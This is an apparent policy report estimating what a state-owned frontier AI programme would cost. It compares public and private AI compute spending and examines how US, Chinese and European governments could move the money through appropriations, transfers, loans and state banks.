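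The reply holds only for some of the money. Amazon's spending on warehouses and trucks can't be used to train AI models. Machines spread across many sites are also harder to use for one large training run, which needs fast links between its chips. A company that diverted these machines would lose the customers they serve. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, can't rank the hyperscalers' three main uses of their chips: renting them to customers, supplying their own labs and running their own products.

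AI capex is therefore a fair measure of the capacity that companies could draw on, but it poorly reflects what they currently put into research. It is the right denominator for spending on public computing, but public research spending would be better compared with what the labs spend on research and training.

### Who owns the machines

Data on who owns the world's large AI clusters offer a check on the spending figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper based on Epoch AI's data, sorts these clusters by owner. Companies' share of the computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Most of the remainder belongs to projects with mixed ownership, or to private projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

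Epoch AI found that public owners' computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, while companies' grew 2.7-fold. If both rates continued and mixed projects kept their share, public owners would have held about 11% of the total in early 2026 and would hold 7% in early 2027.

Comparing spending gives a similar result. Public spending on computing in the United States, China and Europe was between $17 billion and $63 billion in 2025. The four American companies spent about $250 billion on AI capex, and large Chinese technology companies spent about $60 billion on all capex. On those figures, governments paid for 5% to 17% of the total, and nearly all of that government spending was in China. Including other private owners, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, would lower the governments' share.

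Newer chip data support the lower half of that range. By Epoch AI's count, 29% of the world's AI computing power was owned by someone other than the five largest US hyperscalers at the end of 2025. That 29% includes xAI, smaller cloud companies and Chinese internet companies, so it doesn't measure public ownership. If governments and universities had owned 15% of all AI chips, they would have held more than half of those outside the five companies. The 15% more likely reflects which clusters appear in the data, since companies publish less about their machines than public owners do. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the dataset behind the ownership figures, also warns of uneven coverage across sectors.

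The supercomputer data count any company-owned cluster as private, presumably including those owned by state telecom operators such as China Mobile. The "China" category in the chip data covers companies based in the country, not machines owned by its government. Beijing may therefore have more influence over AI computing than the public share suggests. Governments elsewhere can also use more computing than they own by renting it from private owners.

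### Common faults in published comparisons

Many comparisons treat all of the companies' capex as AI spending. Recorded Future wrote that American "AI capital expenditure" would pass $320 billion in 2025. That is close to the four hyperscalers' total planned capex for the year, of which CreditSights attributed only about $200 billion to AI. Estimates for US hyperscalers also leave out AI investment by private companies and firms in Asia, as Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out.

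The same mistake can inflate public spending figures. Recorded Future gives $11.2 billion for federal "AI and IT" research in fiscal 2025, which is easy to misquote as an AI budget. Its breakdown puts core AI in civilian agencies at just under $2 billion.

Comparisons with China often confuse money raised by start-ups with money spent on equipment. Lee reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025. Lee calls the 23-fold difference a gap in "private capital spending", but the figures measure investment in AI companies. Capital Group's capital expenditure figures, which Lee also gives, show a gap of about 7.5 times.

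Lee also compares $7.2 billion of US federal AI contracts with China's reported plan for 2 trillion yuan of data centres. Lee warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, but doesn't mention that the contracts cover 30 months and the Chinese plan covers five years. The annual averages are about $2.9 billion for the US contracts and $59 billion for the Chinese plan.

Some sources present forecasts as money already spent. The description of Vanguard's chart, for example, lists $777 billion for 2026 under actual spending, though the year isn't over.

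Public money can also appear on both sides of a comparison. Chinese government guidance funds invest in many of the firms in private investment databases. Recorded Future acknowledges that its figures for guidance fund investment and private investment probably overlap, so adding them would count some deals twice, and dividing one by the other would include some of the same money in both the numerator and the denominator.

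International totals also mix money at different budget stages. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Washington think tank's index of 185 government-backed projects, combines announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, and warns that its sources don't consistently separate them. One entry, Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, has a budget of $3.54 billion and just over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or almost $900,000 per chip. Epoch AI's power estimates imply about 2.4 kilowatts for each chip of this generation. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a chip and its share of the site would cost around $120,000. Most of the budget must be for something other than those chips, and counting it all as computing would overstate the amount of hardware about sevenfold.

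## What an in-house frontier programme would cost

A state that wanted to train frontier models itself would have to match only what one leading lab uses to develop models, not the hyperscalers. At 2026 prices, that would cost about $45 billion a year for five years, including buildings, chips, electricity, staff and security. Matching only the power a leading lab had for research at the end of 2025 would cost about $10 billion a year. Keeping up with the labs' plans for 2027 would cost about $138 billion.

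### What one lab uses for research

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, out of total costs of $34 billion, according to the audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The research figure includes $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron believes went mostly towards training models. This was 62% of the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft that year.

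Anthropic's share is similar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and its own use of its models. Its computing bill rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the share held, Anthropic was then spending about $26 billion a year on research computing. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and half to two-thirds of that is $25 to $33 billion.

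These sums go out of date quickly. Anthropic's research computing cost only $4.1 billion in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports.

Most of this money pays for work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. An estimate that covers only that run would therefore miss more than half of the computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the other uses: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before the final run, and models that the company never releases. A newcomer might need even more experiments, because it would have to repeat some that the labs have done but not published.

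### Whether a ministry could copy a lab

Investors paid for OpenAI's research in 2025. Its revenue was $13.07 billion, but serving customers and marketing to them cost $13.23 billion. The objection that a lab can afford its research only because it has customers therefore doesn't hold for OpenAI that year.

In early 2026, Anthropic kept 66% of its $16.29 billion in revenue, or about $10.8 billion, after the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. That was more than it spent on research computing, but it still planned to raise outside money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in $56 to $63 billion. OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in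 2026* (2026).

A lab can use revenue to pay for its research, but the research still needs the same amount of computing. A ministry would have to cover the whole cost from its budget, so the right figure to match is the lab's total spending, without subtracting revenue.

Machines shared between customers and research are a harder problem. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that most chips at one large Amazon site served Anthropic's customers. In the evening, when fewer customers were using them, Anthropic ran training on some of the chips, then paused it the next day. Part of its research therefore ran on machines that customer demand had already justified buying. A ministry with a few thousand users would have little such spare capacity and would have to buy machines for research alone, as the estimate below assumes.

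Sharing computing between research and customers also makes the 66% uncertain, because Anthropic manages it as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

Labs also have suppliers with a stake in their success. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing and resell its models (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). A ministry would probably buy on ordinary commercial terms, and it would pay more if it were in a hurry. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

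The premise survives these objections, but a ministry would pay more than a lab for the same amount of research.

### The price of a gigawatt

Analysts usually measure AI data centres by their electrical power. Published prices for a gigawatt, including the chips, range from $29 billion to $60 billion.

Epoch AI (2025) is the source of both the lowest figure, $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, and one of the higher ones, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The first is lower because cooling and other equipment use part of a facility's power, which leaves less for servers. Multiplying a site's total power by the server-power figure would therefore overstate its cost by about half.

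*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports two more figures per gigawatt: $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure reflected later, more expensive chips. The next generation, Vera Rubin, does cost more, at up to $47 billion per gigawatt according to the server assembler Foxconn, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

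Actual plans can be checked against these prices. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Stargate programme had about seven gigawatts planned and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion. That is about $57 billion per gigawatt.

| Estimate | $ billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, total facility power | 29 |
| Bernstein | 35 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 38 |
| Epoch AI, server power | 44 |
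| Foxconn, next-generation chips | up to 47 |
| Nvidia | 50–60 |
| Stargate, calculated from its plans | about 57 |

The three cases below assume costs of $40 billion, $50 billion and $60 billion, with about 70% of each going to servers and networking. That share was 68% in Epoch AI's $44 billion estimate. In Foxconn's $47 billion figure, 3,557 server racks at $9.1 million each account for 69%.

### Replacing chips and paying for power

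The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including the cost of capital. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

New chips also do more work with the same electricity. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year. At that rate, a site that replaced its chips after four years would have nearly four times as much computing power on the same electricity. The leading labs' computing power has been growing that much in a single year, so a state that only replaced its chips would still fall behind.

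Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that run at 71% of capacity on average, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. Over a year, that comes to about $0.6 billion per gigawatt. Maintenance, site staff and other running costs add $0.3 billion. Foxconn puts power alone at $1.3 billion, which is still less than 3% of what the site costs to build.

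### Three cases

The low case is one gigawatt, about half the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The state's chips would be newer than OpenAI's, so they would do more computing per watt, but the programme would start at least a year behind the leading labs.

The middle case assumes three gigawatts. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Half to two-thirds of that is 2.5 to 4 gigawatts.

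OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an example. The high case assumes half of that, or six gigawatts.

Chips last five years in the low case, four in the middle case and three in the high case. The estimate spreads the cost of replacing them evenly over time, so with a four-year life the state pays for one and a quarter sets of chips in five years. The state also pays the full cost of the buildings in those five years.

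**Staff** costs are harder to estimate because labs pay people partly in shares, which a ministry can't offer. Excluding share-based pay and some other items improved Anthropic's operating result for the first nine months of 2026 by $5.3 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's headcount at about 5,300. That works out to as much as $1.3 million a year per employee on top of salaries, though the excluded items probably also include charges for the company's donation programme.

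The low case therefore assumes 1,000 people at $1 million a year each, the middle case 2,000 at $1.5 million, and the high case 4,000 at $2 million. The high case comes to $8 billion a year. OpenAI's research spending outside Microsoft was $8.6 billion in 2025, but that probably included some computing from other suppliers.

Security is the least certain cost. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for closer government involvement in frontier research, argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. A government would presumably want better security for its own programme, including guarded buildings, separate networks and staff with security clearances. There seems to be no published price for this at a frontier lab, so the 10%, 25% and 50% that the three cases add to the cost of buildings and staff are guesses. The cases add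 nothing for chips, which cost the same in a secure building.

| $ billion a year, five-year average | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power, gigawatts | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Buildings and power equipment | 2.4 | 9.0 | 21.6 |
| Chips and networking, with replacement | 5.6 | 26.3 | 84.0 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| Other running costs | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Staff | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
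| Security | 0.3 | 3.0 | 14.8 |
| Total per year | 10.2 | 44.9 | 138.0 |
| Total over five years | 51 | 224 | 690 |

The chips and networking row covers both experiments and final training runs. If a final run used all the chips for 100 days, it would take 27% of a year's computing and leave the rest for experiments. That fits the finding that final runs use a minority of research computing.

The cost depends most on the number of gigawatts. Adding one gigawatt to the middle case costs nearly $14 billion a year, while doubling the number of staff costs less than $4 billion, including their share of security. If the state bought all its chips at the start and replaced them all in the fifth year, it would pay for two full sets, and the middle case would rise to about $61 billion a year. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. A rise of that size in chip and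 networking prices would add about $8 billion a year.

Computing in the middle case costs $39 billion a year, excluding staff and security, which is more than the labs pay now. Anthropic pays roughly $26 billion, and Epoch AI's yearly cost for three gigawatts is about the same. Much of the difference arises because the state would pay for its buildings within five years, though it would still own them afterwards. The middle case also assumes a higher price per gigawatt than Epoch AI's model.

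OpenAI's plans provide a check on the high case. The company expects to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. That averages $171 billion a year. If half to two-thirds of that went to research, it would be $86 to $114 billion a year, compared with $115 billion of computing costs in the high case.

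But OpenAI may never spend that much, because the plan depends on $840 billion of revenue over the same period. Similarly, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic needs yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments. If revenue falls short, the labs will have to cut back, and a state could keep up with them for less than the high-case cost.

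### Published estimates

In the best-known estimate, Berg and Ho start from a budget rather than from what a frontier programme needs. They estimate how much computing the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP as it did on earlier projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which they put at about $122 billion today. At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA received about 0.8%, equivalent to $244 billion.

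By one estimate, spending at the Apollo rate for three years could produce a training run by the end of 2027 that used about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. The project would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Berg and Ho assume that the government would pool the companies' computing in one project, and they leave open how far it would rely on the private sector, so their estimate is not for an in-house programme as this report uses the term. Their figures also describe what the country has been willing to spend on other things, so they don't show that a state would need $122 billion a year to match one lab. The middle case costs little more than a third of that.

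They calculate that the 27 million chips would require 7.4 gigawatts, but this assumes 40% utilisation. At full power, the chips would need about 18.5 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 7.4 gigawatts would cost $296 billion, far below the $732 billion that three years at the Apollo rate would provide. The full 18.5 gigawatts would cost $740 billion, almost the same as that budget.

Other published figures cover either a single site or a much larger project. One leading data centre could cost $200 billion within a few years, according to an Epoch AI study reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. In the middle case, building and equipping three gigawatts would cost $150 billion. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast *Situational Awareness*, predicted that around 2026 or 2027 Washington would be asking whether it needed a Manhattan Project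 for AI. A prediction market based on the forecast, *“Manhattan Project” for AGI before 2029?*, would resolve to yes only if the government project spent $1 trillion on computing. Even the high case would cost less than that over five years.

### As a share of defence budgets and GDP

The table compares the three cases with rounded defence budgets for about 2025: $1 trillion for the United States, $260 billion for China, $100 billion for Germany, $85 billion for Britain and $58 billion for France. China's figure is its official budget, which leaves out some military spending. For GDP, the table uses $30.5 trillion for the United States, the amount implied by Berg and Ho's calculation, and approximate 2025 figures of $20.6 trillion for China, $5.1 trillion for Germany, $4.1 trillion for Britain and $3.4 trillion for France.

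| Yearly cost as a share of | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence budget | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| Chinese defence budget | 4% | 17% | 53% |
| German defence budget | 10% | 45% | 138% |
| British defence budget | 12% | 53% | 162% |
| French defence budget | 18% | 77% | 238% |
| US GDP | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Chinese GDP | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| German GDP | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| British GDP | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
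| French GDP | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

On the table's five-year averages, the middle case would take a smaller share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, and the high case would take a slightly larger one. If the government paid for all the sites and the first set of chips within two years, the middle case would cost $75 billion a year during that time, or 0.25% of GDP. The high case would cost $180 billion a year, or 0.6%, which is between the Manhattan and Apollo peaks.

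Private companies have already passed both peaks. Epoch AI estimated that total investment in AI data centres could exceed $300 billion by the end of 2025, about 1% of US GDP. That total built up over several years, whereas the two peaks are yearly rates.

China would probably get less computing for the same money. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centres are much more cost-efficient, almost entirely because of differences in hardware and construction. The Chinese percentages in the table assume American prices, so matching an American lab could take a larger share of China's budget than listed. The same analysis finds that unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200 chip would make the two countries' raw computing performance extremely close.

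Only the low case would leave a single European country with most of its defence budget. The middle case would take about half of Germany's or Britain's defence budget and more than three quarters of France's. If all EU countries shared the cost of the middle case, it would equal about 10% of the €381 billion they spent on defence in 2025.

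## How a state could move the money

An in-house frontier programme would cost about $45 billion a year in the middle case. The American and Chinese economies could both afford that, but the two governments would raise the money very differently. A US president can redirect only about $6 billion of defence money a year without a new law. China's leaders can spread the cost across state companies, banks and local governments without a line item in the national budget. European leaders would first have to agree among themselves.

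### Yearly appropriations

Congress could grant the whole sum through regular appropriations, which have no fixed ceiling, but the process is slow. The Pentagon submitted its fiscal 2026 request in June 2025. Appropriators agreed on $838.7 billion the following January, more than three months into the fiscal year, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That was $8.4 billion more than the request. By then the Pentagon had identified over $50 billion in further needs, nearly half of it to fix mismatches between its request and the 2025 reconciliation law, but Congress left out tens of billions of that.

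When its budget is late, the Pentagon works under a continuing resolution. This has happened in 45 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office. Such a resolution holds spending flat, and in the one for fiscal 2026, the U.S. Congress also barred the Pentagon from starting projects that had no money the year before.

A new AI programme would therefore need an exception, which budget officials call an anomaly. Anomalies can be large. According to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the White House asked for $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defence system and more than $20 billion for submarines in a stopgap funding bill running to the end of March 2027.

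### Transfers and reprogramming

The Pentagon can also move money that Congress has already granted. A transfer shifts funds between appropriation accounts, and a reprogramming shifts them within an account (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

For fiscal 2026 the U.S. Congress capped the Pentagon's general transfers at $6.0 billion, or 0.7% of the defence act. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would halve the cap for fiscal 2027. The White House budget office has to approve each transfer, and the money must go to a higher-priority item that meets an "unforeseen" military requirement. A frontier programme that officials had planned for years would probably not qualify. The law also forbids transfers to anything Congress has refused to fund, so the Pentagon couldn't use one to pay for AI computing that Congress had rejected.

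Courts can enforce these conditions, though slowly. In 2019 the Pentagon transferred $2.5 billion to build barriers on the Mexican border. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the transfer was illegal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Border Barrier Litigation* (2020), but the Supreme Court had let construction go ahead while the case continued. An administration willing to risk losing in court might spend the money before the courts reach a final decision.

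Reprogramming within an account has much tighter limits. The Pentagon needs the defence committees' prior approval once changes to a procurement or research line total $15 million or 20% of the line, whichever is less. The Senate Appropriations Committee applies this limit to money added to a line as well as money taken from it, so an AI research line could gain at most $15 million a year without approval. The Army asked Congress to raise the threshold to $25 million for research and $50 million for procurement, but appropriators refused, according to Federal News Network (2026).

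### Supplementals and reconciliation

An emergency supplemental can provide tens of billions of dollars in the middle of a year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House requested $67.1 billion for defence, mostly because of the war with Iran, including $12.1 billion for unnamed classified programmes. The war had begun almost four months earlier. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that in mid-November Congress still had no clear way to pass the request, which would need some Democratic votes in the Senate. A supplemental for a research programme would probably be slow too.

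Reconciliation has produced the largest sum in recent years. The 2025 law gave defence about $150 billion, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026), and the Pentagon can commit the money until September 2029. Little of it went to AI. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) allots $113.3 billion of reconciliation money, and its three lines with AI in their names total $895 million, or 0.8%.

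In practice, reconciliation works only when one party controls the White House and both chambers of Congress. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. On 5 December 2026, White House budget director Russell Vought said the administration wasn't considering reconciliation for the next year, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

### Loans

The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies that make technology important to defence. The 2025 reconciliation law gave it up to $200 billion of lending authority, but the office can currently lend far less than that.

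Under federal budget rules, the cost of a loan is only the amount the government expects to lose on it, called the credit subsidy. If the office lends $1 billion and expects to lose $100 million over the life of the loan, Congress has to provide $100 million. For fiscal 2027, the Department of War asked for $20 billion of subsidy for the $200 billion of authority, which implies an expected loss of about 10%.

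| Office of Strategic Capital | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Lending authority in law | 200 |
| Loans that the fiscal 2026 subsidy could support at a 10% loss | 14 |
| Borrowing authority the White House has released | 4.1 |
| Direct and conditional financing by May 2026 | 1.25 |

The subsidy for fiscal 2026 was $1.4 billion, according to the Department of War (2026). The third row comes from OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account*, and the last row from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026).

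The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital is now moving to much larger loans. Its director said it was concentrating on loans of $1 billion to $5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*. Faturechi and Davis (2026) reported in *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* that in late November the office was considering a $15 billion loan to a single company, Hadrian Automation, to build factories for defence production.

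Loans don't suit an in-house programme because the borrower has to be a company. The office could help a firm build a data centre for the Pentagon to rent, but the firm would own the machines. The Energy Department's loan office, which had more than $289 billion available in January 2026, could help with electricity. It has made a single loan package of $26.5 billion for energy projects in Alabama and Georgia, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*.

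### Moving $50 billion in one year

Suppose the president decides in January 2027 to commit $50 billion to state-owned AI computing by the end of the year. The table shows the most each route could supply.

| Route | Maximum, $ billion | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 6 | An unforeseen need that Congress hasn't refused to fund |
| Loans | 14 | A company borrows the money and owns the site |
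| Regular appropriation | 50 | 60 Senate votes, and cuts elsewhere or a higher total |
| Emergency supplemental | 50 | 60 Senate votes |
| Reconciliation | 0 | The same party in control of Congress and the White House |

Without a new vote, the president could raise at most $20 billion, and only the $6 billion from transfers could buy machines that the state would own. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $6 billion would pay for a site of about 120 megawatts. Spending it would also use up the Pentagon's whole transfer allowance, leaving nothing for fuel prices or a new conflict. The other $44 billion for a one-gigawatt site would need an act of Congress.

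If Congress kept the defence total unchanged, the money would have to come from other defence programmes. The following cuts to the regular fiscal 2027 requests listed by the Congressional Research Service would free almost exactly $50 billion.

| Programme | Regular FY2027 request, $ billion |
|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | 9.1 |
| Missile-warning satellites | 6.9 |
| B-21 bomber | 6.1 |
| Communications satellites | 5.6 |
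| F-47 fighter | 5.0 |
| Satellite launches | 4.5 |
| KC-46A tanker | 4.4 |
| CH-53K helicopter | 4.1 |
| F-15 fighter | 3.9 |
| Total | 49.5 |

Congress would never cancel all nine. It would more likely take smaller amounts from many accounts, as the Senate's appropriators did in November 2026. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports that they added $69 billion of items to their defence bill that the White House had wanted to fund through reconciliation, and cut shipbuilding and research to help pay for them. A committee can therefore rearrange more than $50 billion in a single bill. But much of that money was for munitions, which have established factories and supporters in Congress.

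Some officials would accept such a trade. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep its money for drones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Congress often resists such cuts. The Pentagon requested nothing for the E-7A radar plane in fiscal 2027, but committees in both chambers proposed about $1.5 billion for it.

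Congress could instead raise total spending and borrow the money. An extra $50 billion would add less than 3% to a yearly federal deficit of about $1.8 trillion. No weapons programme would lose funding, but the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

### China: direction without a budget line

A large part of what the Chinese state invests never passes through the government budget that the legislature approves every March. The Communist Party appoints the heads of the big state companies and banks, so it can ask China Mobile to build data centres and a state bank to lend for them. The cost appears in the company's accounts as investment and in the bank's as a loan. If the project fails, the loss shows up years later as lower profits or bad debt.

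Local governments add land, cheap power and investment funds. According to Wang, when Beijing names a priority, provinces and cities rewrite the mandates of their guidance funds to match, private investors follow, and founders move into the favoured field. State investors supplied 82% of new capital for Chinese venture funds in 2024, so few funds can ignore Beijing's priorities.

China could raise sums of the size discussed here. At 6.8 yuan per dollar, $50 billion is 340 billion yuan. China's main semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan for its third round in 2024, mostly from state sources, though it will invest that over many years. The same 340 billion yuan is less than a tenth of what Chinese banks had lent to small and medium-sized technology firms by the end of 2025. Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's forum that some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by about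 30%. The new five-year plan also supports government purchases of computing services, which is another way to pay for data centres that the state doesn't own.

The system wastes a lot of money. Local officials change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that show results before their next review. A data centre is quick to build and easy to show to a superior, whether or not anyone needs it. Developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western provinces where national planners wanted them. Many sites built in this boom have stood idle or run far below capacity.

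The same thing happened with models. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive called the duplication a waste of computing power. Such duplication is especially harmful to a frontier programme because a hundred small clusters can't easily do the work of one large one, and China has a limited supply of advanced chips.

Beijing has responded by taking back control. The central planning agency has tightened approvals for new data centres, and the five-year plan calls for national coordination of where they go. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues in DigiChina's forum that the state can do little more to speed up chip development, so it concentrates on getting more from the chips it has. Wang likewise thinks Chinese AI companies aren't held back by a lack of funding. China is therefore probably limited less by its ability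 to move money than by what that money can buy.

### Europe: several budgets and no common purse

The EU budget is too small and too rigid to pay for a frontier programme alone. It is roughly €190 billion a year, so spending $50 billion (€43 billion) would take more than a fifth of it. Seven-year plans cap spending under each broad heading, and most of the money goes to farming, poorer regions and existing programmes. The treaties also bar the EU from running a deficit. A new seven-year plan needs the agreement of every member state and the consent of the European Parliament. The next one starts in 2028, and a programme left out of it might have to wait until 2035 for a comparable opening.

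National governments have more money but face limits on borrowing. EU rules set reference values of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt, and a state that exceeds them has to follow an agreed spending path. In 2025 the EU loosened this for defence by letting states apply to exceed their path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. The middle case would cost Germany about 0.9% of GDP, so it would fit within that margin if the money counted as defence spending. But a five-year programme starting in 2027 would outlast the exemption.

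Germany also changed its constitution in 2025 to exempt most defence spending, and spending on intelligence and cybersecurity, from its own debt limit. France has no similar room to borrow because its deficit is above 5% of GDP. Britain is outside the EU's rules but has set its own limits on borrowing and debt.

If EU countries pooled their money, they could all afford a frontier AI project, at about a tenth of what they spend on defence. But each parliament would have to vote for its share, and the governments would have to agree on who hosts the data centre, whose secrecy rules apply, who may use the model and what happens if a member leaves. France and Germany have argued for years over which companies should lead their joint fighter aircraft project, and the work on a frontier model would be harder to divide among countries.

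The EU can act quickly when its governments want the same thing. In 2025 it took about two months to approve €150 billion of loans for joint arms purchases, which can include AI for defence. But each state decides what to buy and has to repay its loans from its own budget.

### Is the gap a choice?

The case that governments could match a frontier lab if they wanted to is short:

1. An in-house frontier programme would cost a small share of national output.
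2. States have found sums of that size before.
3. So the gap between public and private AI spending reflects a choice, not an inability to pay.

The first premise is sound for the United States and China, where the middle case costs 0.15% and 0.2% of GDP. It is weaker for a single European country, which would have to pay around 1% of GDP.

History supports the second premise. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both took a larger share of US output at their peaks. In March 2020 Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks, and that summer EU leaders agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together. But all four were responses to a war, a contest with a rival power or a pandemic. They show how much states can spend when most politicians see an emergency, and few governments yet treat AI as one.

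The state as a whole can choose to fund a frontier programme, but no single official can. An American president who wants one needs Congress to fund it. Several hundred legislators could vote for the money if they agreed that the programme mattered more than other uses of it.

Competing demands are the most obvious reason a state might not move the money. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) cites an estimate that the war with Iran cost $34 billion to $42 billion, almost as much as a year of the middle case. The war has drained the operating accounts that pay for training, maintenance and most AI software. Lackey works for a company that sells such software and wants Congress to fund it separately, but the Navy's chief has also described cuts to flight hours and exercises. A state could still move the money by giving something else up, but for the people who would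 have to cut other programmes, the sacrifice would be larger than a fraction of a percent of GDP suggests.

Data centres take years to build, but Congress usually grants money one year at a time. A five-year programme needs five appropriations from at least three Congresses. If one Congress halved the budget, the state might own buildings with no chips in them. Companies can sign longer contracts more freely, whereas the fiscal 2026 defence act requires specific approval for any multi-year procurement contract above $500 million.

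Congress can give that approval. The same act allows contracts of up to seven years for several missiles, and the 2025 reconciliation money lasts four years. But such exceptions need lasting support, and some senators already dislike them. Roll Call quotes Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations panel, complaining about shortfalls that arose when Washington treated one-time infusions as a replacement for regular funding.

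Pay rules involve less money but could matter as much. The middle case assumes $1.5 million a year for each of 2,000 people, while the main federal pay scale stops just under $200,000. The usual way around this is to have a contractor run a government laboratory, as at Los Alamos. But the fiscal 2026 act bars the Pentagon from setting up new research centres of this kind. It also limits spending on technical staff at the existing ones to $2.9 billion, slightly less than the $3 billion payroll in the middle case. The limit exempts staff funded by the intelligence budgets, and the Energy Department has its own laboratories, so a determined government could still find a place for the programme. It would then have to justify to Congress paying some public researchers several times the president's salary.

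Companies might also buy the chips first. The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, and a $50 billion state order would equal 7% of that. A state could afford to outbid them, but many chips are already committed to buyers under long contracts. Since 1950 the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, has let the US president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. Using it would get the state its chips by delaying an American company's data centre. The act would also work less well on the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most advanced chips and memory.

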